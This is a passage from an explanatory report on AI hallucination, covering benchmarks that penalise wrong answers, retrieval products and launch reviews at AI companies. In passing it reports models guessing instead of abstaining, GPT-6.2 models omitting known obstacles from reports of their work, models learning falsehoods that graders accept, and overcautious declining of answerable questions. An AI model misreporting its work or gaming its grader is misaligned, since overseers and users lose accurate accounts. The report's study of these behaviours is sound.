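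The public record shows that Apple and Google each released a product that made errors while under pressure to catch up with OpenAI. Apple was also advertising its new iPhones as built for AI. But nearly every company wants to grow at nearly every launch, including the launches that go well, so this motive can't explain why one product had more errors than another. Proving that a company released a product despite known errors because it expected to gain users would require internal evidence, such as a launch review that compares the error rate with the expected gain.

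Reuters reported, citing two people, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers at Meta for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This is evidence of pressure to make the bots more engaging, but it does not show that anyone wrote the rule about accuracy for that reason. The lawyers may only have been listing the statements Meta had to prohibit.

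Errors also get through when a company takes precautions. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes an experiment in which the American news site used AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. An error appeared despite guardrails. Such an error isn't evidence that anyone put a metric ahead of accuracy.

### The case for releasing early

The best argument for an early release is that real use exposes faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100,000. A test of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including a faulty one. To have a 95% chance, a company would need to check about 300,000 answers, which would cost $1.5 million at $5 each. A product that gives a million answers a day would produce about ten faulty answers on its first day.

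Real users also do things that testers don't think of. OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually, partly because it can't predict in a laboratory how people will use or misuse them. Google's experience supports this. A year of trials had not prepared it for questions such as how many rocks to eat, but within two weeks of the launch it knew which kinds of question and source to restrict. Another year of the same tests might not have taught it much more.

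The argument applies to rare or unexpected faults, and the Post's were neither. If 17% of scripts have a fault, a tester who reads 20 scripts has a 98% chance of finding at least one faulty script. Three rounds of testing had already shown the Post that its scripts were unreliable, and the public then heard the same kinds of error. The Post could still learn from a launch whether people wanted a personalised podcast, but it could find the misquotations through testing.

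Early release also works only if somebody recognises the errors. People immediately spotted the advice to put glue on pizza, but a wrong drug dose or an invented quotation can go unreported for months unless the company itself checks a sample of real answers.

The harm a fault does then depends on how quickly the company corrects it. In a product that gives 100 million answers a day, a fault in one answer in 100,000 produces 1,000 false answers a day. About 2,000 people receive a false answer if the company notices and fixes the fault within two days, and about 90,000 do if that takes three months. Apple took more than six weeks after the BBC complained to withdraw its news summaries from ordinary users, even though the errors were public and the fix was to switch the feature off.

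Low harm is just as important, and errors can harm people other than the user. At most, the people who see a beta label accept the risk of errors such as false quotations. The person misquoted has not accepted that risk, and neither had the BBC when Apple placed its name beside a story the BBC had not published.

Labels would help users more if they gave the measured error rate. "In our last test, reviewers rejected two thirds of these scripts" gives listeners far more information than "beta", which can mean almost anything. Gmail kept the "beta" label from 2004 to 2009, by which time millions of people relied on it every day. A company might reasonably fear that nobody would use a product labeled with its error rate. If that fear is right, the vaguer label attracts people who would have avoided the product had they known how often it fails.

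The Post's app advised listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, according to Chappell. But the podcast was meant for people on the move, who can't easily compare what they hear with a written story. Following the advice would also mean reading the articles, which the podcast was supposed to save them from doing.

A smaller release can provide most of the same information with much less harm. If the company with 100 million daily answers starts with 1% of them, a fault in one answer in 100,000 still produces about ten false answers a day, rather than 1,000. The Post had an even better test group in its own journalists, who knew the stories and found serious errors within two days. A longer trial in the newsroom could have shown whether the fixes were working before the podcast misquoted anyone in public.

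## Scoring that charges for wrong answers

One way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this in September 2025. They begin by explaining why models make things up.

### Why training leaves some errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues proved that the resulting base model will produce some falsehoods even if every statement in the training text is true.

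The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a tester mixes true statements with equally many plausible false ones, and treats the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. A model that accepts many false statements gives them enough probability that it will sometimes write them. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

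V and E are the numbers of valid and false responses to a question. For a birthday, the two valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are false, so V/E is about half a percent. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that misjudges 10% of the mixture will therefore write falsehoods at least roughly 20% of the time.

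Models judge well when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. For facts like these, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

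The exact bound is lower because it also subtracts δ, 2/E and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last two terms total about one percentage point with a billion examples and about 12 points with a million, so the bound is mainly informative for very large training sets.

Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted one. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text.

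None of this makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every question they couldn't answer. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. One of their proofs lists all possible models, pairs each with a question, and defines the correct answer to differ from that model's answer. Another uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

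The two papers conflict less than they seem to because they define hallucination differently. Mohsin and colleagues count any output other than the right answer, and their halting proof requires the model to reply yes or no. They prove that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model that is allowed to decline could still avoid stating falsehoods. Whether it does depends on what its developers reward after pretraining.

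### How ordinary grading rewards a guess

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines). Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave "I don't know" no credit. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, so a confident wrong answer can occasionally be marked correct.

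Ten benchmarks is a small selection, and the criticism applies to some more than others. It applies less to coding tests, because a programmer can run a faulty fix and see it fail, while a reader can't test a false date that way. Still, developers advertise these benchmarks when they launch a model, so the finding matters more than one would expect from only ten.

Researchers had already built separate tests for hallucination, and some penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues think such tests can't fix the problem alone, and contrast it with a model's habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly". One extra test could fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But a model that declines to answer loses points on nearly every other test, so improving its hallucination score lowers its other scores.

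### Stating a confidence target

They propose changing the popular tests themselves. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This penalty comes from rearranging the formula for the answering threshold in the discussion of abstention.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
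|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Exams for people have used the same idea. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine subtract marks for wrong answers. The American SAT used to subtract a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which made a blind guess worth zero points on average.

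Stating the target in the question matters as much as the penalty. Higher penalties favor more cautious models, so if testers don't disclose the penalty, developers can reasonably complain that they weren't told how cautious a model to build. If the target is in the question, a single model can do best at every target by adjusting its caution. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several targets and seeing whether the errors fall as the target rises.

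Current models may not pass that check, since GPT-5 mini barely reacted to a higher stated penalty in the I-CALM experiment. Adding a sentence to existing tests would probably change little at first. The benefit would have to come later, from developers who train models to earn the points.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has one short answer, and the models can't search the web. The answer to one question is the heating value of a ton of coal coke, to one decimal place.

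The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't state the penalty. The test therefore adopts half of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Another AI model sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*), and the firm calculates

Score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

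The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong.

At launch, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions and a score of about −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of questions correctly but had the best score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% correctly but scored higher than GPT-5 because it guessed much less often.

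### Two models that trade places

The size of the penalty for wrong answers determines which of two models from September 2026 scores higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 15%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, with a rate of 51%.

For Argon, 15% of the remaining 50 questions is 7.5 wrong answers in a hundred. For Astra, 51% of the remaining 37 is about 18.9. Subtracting the penalty for each wrong answer gives the following scores:

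| Penalty | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 50 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 44 |
| 4 | 20 | −12 |

On accuracy alone, Astra leads by 13 points. With the firm's penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the two nearly tie, with published scores of 42 and 43 calculated from unrounded data. The ranking flips at a penalty of about 1.14 (13/11.4), where the deduction for Astra's extra errors cancels the credit for its extra right answers. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 1 to 1.3.

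A penalty of 1.14 corresponds to a confidence target of 53%. Astra is the better choice for someone who would act on an answer that is slightly more likely right than wrong, and Argon is better for someone who needs more certainty. The company in the earlier examples, which lost 0.25 from an average error, would prefer Astra by 10 points. The user, who lost 4, would prefer Argon by 32.

### The latest results

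Artificial Analysis has published two hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Argon at its high reasoning setting, 15% and 4%, which come from different versions of its test. In October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The firm warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so the drop from 15% to 4% is not evidence that Google improved Argon in a month.

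The rate also depends on the reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, and the firm's October article on that model gave 11% at high effort. The table adds figures from that article and from the firm's November article on GPT-6.2.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Test version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | Original | 15% |
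| GPT-6 Astra | Max | Original | 51% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | Original | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 1.1 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 1.1 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 1.1 | 59% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its max setting, has the best overall score, though it is not one of the cautious models. Its accuracy is 79% and its score is 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. That makes its hallucination rate around 57%, meaning that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. It leads because its accuracy is so high. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, its score would fall to about 31. Argon would beat that if it got more than about 41% of the new questions right.

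### A test of products that answer from documents

Businesses often want a product that answers only from their own documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three such products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, with both kinds of scoring. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so they were grading their employer's product against its rivals. They published their code and data, and graders from three model families voted on each answer without knowing which product had written it.

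The researchers collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions, gave all three products the same pages, and asked every question three times. For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to test whether the products would decline them, as a product that answers only from the documents should. The penalised score counted any answer to them as wrong, even a true one.

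| Product | Right | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 | Score, penalty 9 | Trap questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 91.6 | 79.3 | 58.8 | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 92.5 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 84.0 | 76.7 | 64.5 | 16.7% |

Google's product ranks first on plain accuracy but last when wrong answers carry a penalty of 9. The products were all between 97% and 98% accurate on the questions they answered, so they differed mainly in when they declined to answer. Documents made a large difference to all of them. Without documents, the OpenAI model got about 56% of the questions wrong.

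The trap questions strongly affect the ranking, although they make up less than 2% of the test. Google's product answered 53 of its 54 trap attempts and was right in 33. If those 33 answers counted as correct, Google would lead with a penalty of 1, by 93.8 to OpenAI's 92.9. OpenAI would still win with a penalty of 4, but its lead would shrink from 6.9 points to 2.4. CustomGPT.ai would no longer overtake Google even with a penalty of 9 (66.5 against 69.8).

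Whether the special rule is fair depends on the buyer. A buyer who asks about public facts is not harmed when the model correctly fills a gap from memory. A hospital asking about its own patients would get an invented answer, because no model has memorised its records. Do Rosario and colleagues say they did not test private documents, so the claim about hospitals is a reasonable guess.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Google's and OpenAI's products were told to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not, which if anything put the researchers' own product at a disadvantage. Google's product ran on a smaller Flash model with minimal reasoning because of limits on the researchers' account. The 18 trap questions are too few to distinguish OpenAI's product from CustomGPT.ai's, but more than enough to distinguish both from Google's.

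The study cost under $900 in model fees. A business choosing a supplier could run a similar study on its own documents and add a few dozen questions that it knows can't be answered from them.

### An exam that requires every attempt to be right

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, penalizes errors differently. It consists of easy questions, such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles, each repeated several times. A model earns credit for a group of questions only if it is right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. When one success was enough to earn credit, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

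The gap shows that leading models can do nearly all of these tasks but don't do them every time. How serious the gap is depends on the number of attempts. If a model is right 99.2% of the time on each attempt and its errors are independent, it will get every attempt right in about 92% of groups with ten attempts each, but in only about 45% of groups with a hundred. The chance of a mistake on any one attempt at an easy question could therefore be much lower than the 7.6% failure rate in the score.

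The exam also gives no credit for declining. That makes sense for questions every model should be able to answer, but it means the exam measures consistency and doesn't reward a model for identifying questions it would get wrong.

### Who sets the penalty

The size of the penalty depends on a judgement about how much harm an error does, and it can determine which model wins. Jackson and colleagues set it at 1 and suggest that a future version might use 0.5. At 0.5, Astra would have beaten Argon by about 7 points in September instead of roughly tying with it.

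Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would match the harm in real use, but say this is impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the question states it. That makes the scoring fair to developers, but buyers still need to know which penalty suits their own use. The simplest solution is to publish the shares of right and wrong answers, so that anyone can apply their own penalty. The paper by do Rosario and colleagues partly addresses this by reporting results under four penalties.

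The way a firm combines scores can also change which model ranks higher. In Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. With the September figures, these weights would give Argon 9.25 points and Astra 8.75, so Argon would lead on this part of the index even though Astra scored higher on the test itself. Neither ranking is wrong, but few people who glance at a leaderboard will know that it reflects one weighting among many.

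Developers who grade their own models have even more freedom. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and that the company changed the figure the same day. OpenAI said it had corrected its numbers to give the best estimate of the model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Variation of that size is normal for a test on which models score 60%, but it is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. The 51% from Artificial Analysis is compatible with such a low rate because it comes from deliberately hard questions and leaves out the ones Astra got right.

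### Whether models will decline too much

Penalizing wrong answers can favor models that decline to answer. On the original AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues mention this as a limitation but found that no model behaved that way. The lowest attempt rate was 42% of the questions, and the next lowest was 65%.

Answering nothing scored so well partly because the questions were hard. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right, as it might on everyday questions, scores 80, while a silent model scores 0. Penalties are therefore less likely to produce useless models if the test includes plenty of questions that a good model should answer correctly.

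It is much easier for a model to do well on hallucination rate alone, because it can decline to answer. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A small model can't hold many obscure facts, and a buyer who chose this one for its low rate would get very few answers, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

Training with a penalty could go wrong if the model can't distinguish its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. Suppose it would be right on half of a set of questions but can't identify which half. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, it would lose points on average by answering, so training would teach it to decline every question. That policy is correct for someone who really does lose 4 from an error, but the model may apply it too broadly and start to decline other questions it would have got right.

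Some products already decline to answer when the page contains the answer. In the retrieval study, CustomGPT.ai's product did so 289 times and Google's only 4 times. In most of those 289 cases, CustomGPT.ai's search had returned nothing, so the product needed a better search, not a lower threshold for answering. A penalised score can't distinguish failed searches from excessive caution, so a developer also has to look at what the product had retrieved when it declined.

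### Whether short questions predict real use

AA-Omniscience questions are in English and require a single name, number or date, recalled from memory. People ask chatbots for explanations, plans and summaries, and the product can often search the web. GPT-5, a model from one of the companies the test ranks, wrote the test, and Jackson and colleagues say this could favour models from the same family. The test's instructions encourage the model to admit ignorance. Few users think to include such an instruction, so a product might guess more in ordinary use than on the test.

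Even within the test, the best model depended on the subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A hospital that chose the overall winner would not have got the most reliable model for medicine.

Web access doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a search sometimes fails to settle the question, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess. The retrieval study supports them. Nearly all the wrong answers from Google's and CustomGPT.ai's products came when the search had found something, so the products had usually answered even though the text they found didn't settle the question.

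Longer answers are harder to score. The simplest version of the theory by Kalai and colleagues would count a biography with forty true statements and one false one as an error, which seems too strict. They suggest scoring by degree of hallucination instead. A model can also express doubt without declining to answer, for example by leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant, and a scheme with only three outcomes can't record this.

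Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, test models on 120 legal tasks that end in a finished document. A document with a material hallucination gets zero, even if it meets every other requirement. But a document that fails some other requirement can also get zero, so a model can't lower its score by submitting a doubtful document instead of nothing. For a lawyer, a memo that cites an invented case is worse than no memo, and the test would have to give such a memo a negative score to reflect this.

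AA-Omniscience is probably best at predicting what a model does when it lacks a fact and can't look it up. Someone choosing a product for medical or legal research needs a test of the real product, including its search tool, on questions from that field.

### Whether laboratories respond

Penalty scoring will make products more reliable only if developers change their training in response. Hallucination rates have fallen for some models since AA-Omniscience began, but it is hard to say why.

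Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in late 2025, at 13, and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. These figures imply that it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong. Ten months later Argon got 50% right and only 7.5% wrong, though it was 5 points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A company that cared only about accuracy would have been unhappy with that drop, so it looks as though Google deliberately made its models more willing to decline, or at least accepted fewer right answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

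OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its researchers helped write the case against rewarding guesses in September 2025, when GPT-5 was the company's current model. The hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. By then, Artificial Analysis had already made the test part of its overall index. The increase suggests that publishing the argument and counting errors on a leaderboard were not enough to lower the rate.

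Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate did fall with the next generation, to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was also slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement, within one company and on one version of the test, is the clearest sign that OpenAI changed how its models handle uncertainty. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% on the newer version gives no sign of further progress.

These figures can't show that a leaderboard caused any of the changes. Both companies had other reasons to reduce false answers, including lawsuits, business customers who run their own tests, and their own researchers' interest in the problem. Better evidence would be a developer's statement that it trains its models using a score that penalises wrong answers, or an experiment that trains the same model with and without such a score. Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they rewarded small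 models for correct answers, but they did not test a penalty with an option to decline.

A model still gains more from learning facts than from guessing less. Anthropic could raise Fable's score from 67 to 79 by training it to decline every question it now gets wrong, or by teaching it the answers to just half of those questions, since each one would then earn a point instead of losing one. Knowing more would also improve Fable's results on Humanity's Last Exam and every other test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Declining more often would not improve those results and could lower them by removing some lucky guesses.

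## Launch reviews and who can stop a release

Even if a score that penalises errors shows that a company's new model makes more false statements than the old one, the company can still release it. That decision depends on the launch review, and above all on whether a bad accuracy result can stop a release.

### How a launch gate works

A launch gate is a required check or approval that can stop a release. Suppose a company wants to update a chatbot that answers health questions. Before testing, it writes down that doctors will grade 2,000 randomly chosen answers, and that it won't release the update if more than 3% contain a serious error. A reviewer from outside the product team signs off on the result. If the update fails, only the chief executive can override the gate, and must give written reasons. The company keeps a record of the results, the decision and who made it.

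A gate without these rules is easy to get around. A company that chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the model meets. If the product team approves its own work, the decision falls to people who have spent months on the product. At the Washington Post, for example, the product team recommended releasing a podcast even though most of its scripts had failed testing. And if nobody records who overruled a reviewer and why, the company can't check later whether the decision was wise.

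The same test can block a release or only track progress. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, a blocking test stops the launch until someone fixes the model or formally accepts the increase. With a tracking test, the company records the 7%, perhaps sets a target for the next version, and launches. Outsiders usually see only the error rate, so they can't tell which kind of test it was unless the company publishes a pass mark or announces a delay.

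Large AI companies already have reviews that can stop a release over severe dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board could delay a launch. The framework does not cover ordinary factual errors.

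### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained that the tests that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by malicious users. It had used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to do so based on imperfect measurements or expert judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

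This was a substantial promise, because OpenAI had based its decision to launch in April on good A/B results. But it didn't say what error rate would block a release, whether a new model had to be at least as accurate as the old one, or who would decide. A company could keep such a promise by discussing hallucination before every launch, even if it never judged the problem serious enough to delay one.

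On 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened a public page of safety results, including hallucination rates, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's statement that it used the results as "one part of our decision-making" about safety and deployment. This does not necessarily mean that a poor result could block a release.

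### What later releases show

OpenAI followed through most clearly on sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a fixed sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

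GPT-5's fast version also produced 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and its reasoning version produced 78% fewer than o3. GPT-5 would have passed a review that could block a release over factual errors, so these results can't show whether OpenAI had such a review.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is a better test of the promise. According to Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card, 8.8% of responses from GPT-5.1's reasoning version contained a major error, up from 7.3% for GPT-5. If OpenAI had both figures before the launch, it released GPT-5.1 despite a decline that it had promised would block a release. But the card was published a month after the launch, and OpenAI may not have made the comparison any earlier. The rise may also be partly due to chance, since reliably detecting a difference of that size would require grading about 5,300 responses from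 each model.

| Model | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Far fewer major errors than earlier models |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Major errors in 5.8% of responses, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
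| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Models' reports on their own work | More omissions of known obstacles than GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI gave no pass mark with its hallucination results for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also simulated a launch. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used another model to label the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, apparently including fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider them particularly high-risk, because the overall rate of fabrication was very low and the labelling model was imprecise. It also did not list them among the changes that seemed statistically significant. These are reasonable grounds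 for a launch. But an imprecise labeller makes mistakes about both the old and new models' replies, so its imprecision makes the increases uncertain but does not rule them out.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to undergo a blocking evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The card does not describe its hallucination tests as blocking.

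OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes the most recent case. One of its main findings, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model might deliver a market analysis without mentioning that it had been unable to open one of the files. Such omissions are a matter of deception or reliability, both of which OpenAI had promised to treat as blocking concerns, but it released the models anyway. When it found that the models had also become easier to trick into helping with high-risk requests, it adjusted their refusal behaviour. The promise left room for judgement, so the release doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it, but a measured decline in honesty evidently doesn't stop a launch automatically.

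Google's practice is harder to compare. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model reaches critical levels of dangerous capability, such as helping to make weapons or manipulating people. None of the headings in the report's first 90 pages concerns factual accuracy, although one part examines cheating and overreach. Google measures accuracy elsewhere, including in the FACTS tests.

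Anthropic reports on accuracy in its system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic tested the model for invented facts and for hallucinations about the input, and found it better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. As with GPT-5, the results improved, so they don't show what Anthropic would have done about a decline.

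No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has ever held back a model because it made too many factual errors. Models have been held back for other reasons. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. But companies rarely announce the versions they reject, so they could have rejected one for inaccuracy without outsiders knowing.

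### Accuracy as a guardrail metric

A company could add accuracy as a guardrail metric in the A/B tests it already runs. A guardrail metric must not get worse if a change is to ship, even if the main metric improves. Airbnb uses guardrails to protect measures such as revenue. In 2021 Tatiana Xifara of Airbnb reported that the guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month. Teams launched about 80% of these after discussion and dropped the rest, so the guardrails stopped some launches without halting releases altogether.

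To use accuracy this way, the company grades a random sample of answers from each version. Suppose it wants to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7%. The formula for the size of an A/B test, with *p* as the average error rate of 6%, gives

n = 16 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.02² ≈ 2,300

The company therefore needs to grade about 2,300 answers per group to detect the rise, but it could need 400 million users per group to detect it through retention.

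The company also has to decide what happens if the result is unclear. Suppose graders find errors in 5.0% of the old version's answers and 5.8% of the new version's. With 2,300 answers each, the 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate runs from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.1. The update ships if the rule is to block only a statistically significant rise, but it is delayed if the rule is to ship only when a rise of more than one point is unlikely.

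The second rule is safer because a team can't pass by testing too few answers to detect a difference. It requires a larger sample, though. If the two versions are equally accurate, the company needs about 7,600 answers from each to have an 80% chance of passing.

OpenAI can evidently run such a check, since it graded a random sample of A/B test responses for sycophancy before releasing GPT-5. It has not said whether it does the same for factual errors, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

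### Choosing and grading the answers

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one subject. Suppose 5% of answers concern medicines, and the error rate on those doubles from 5% to 10%. The overall error rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, which a sample of 2,300 answers would probably miss. A separate sample of about 450 medicine answers from each version would be enough to detect the doubling.

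The sample should also come from the version that most people use. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings to match what most people use, but in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra it reported the best score at any setting. A product could pass a review based on its best setting even if its fast version makes far more errors.

OpenAI's recent tests on conversations that users had flagged are useful for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes. They are less suitable for deciding whether to release it, because they leave out errors that no user noticed, which are often the ones that matter most, and can favour the new model. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of questions, and their errors are unrelated. If the test consists of questions on which users caught the old model's errors, the old model fails all of them and the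 new one fails about 5%, although they are equally accurate. Real errors are less regular, and OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models", so the size of this bias is unknown.

AI models do much of the grading because they are fast and cheap, but their mistakes make a rise in errors harder to detect. Suppose an AI grader catches 80% of false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the measured rate rises from 8.75% to 10.25%. The company would need about 6,100 answers per group to detect that change, instead of 2,300 with error-free grading.

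A bigger sample can't solve the problem if the new model's errors are also harder to spot. If the grader catches only 60% of them, the new model's measured error rate is 8.85%, and the rise almost disappears from the results. This could easily happen if the company trains the model with the same grader, because the model may learn to write falsehoods that the grader accepts. Wen and colleagues' models learned to do this with human readers.

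The company should therefore use a different grader for the launch gate than for training, and have specialists regrade a few hundred answers without knowing which version wrote them. When OpenAI examined cases where people disagreed with its GPT-5 grader, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. So the specialists need enough time and access to sources, or the company may correct a good grader with worse human judgements.

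### Whether independent sign-off works

A reviewer whose budget and promotion depend on the product's growth has a reason to approve it. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers don't depend on the firms they review. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

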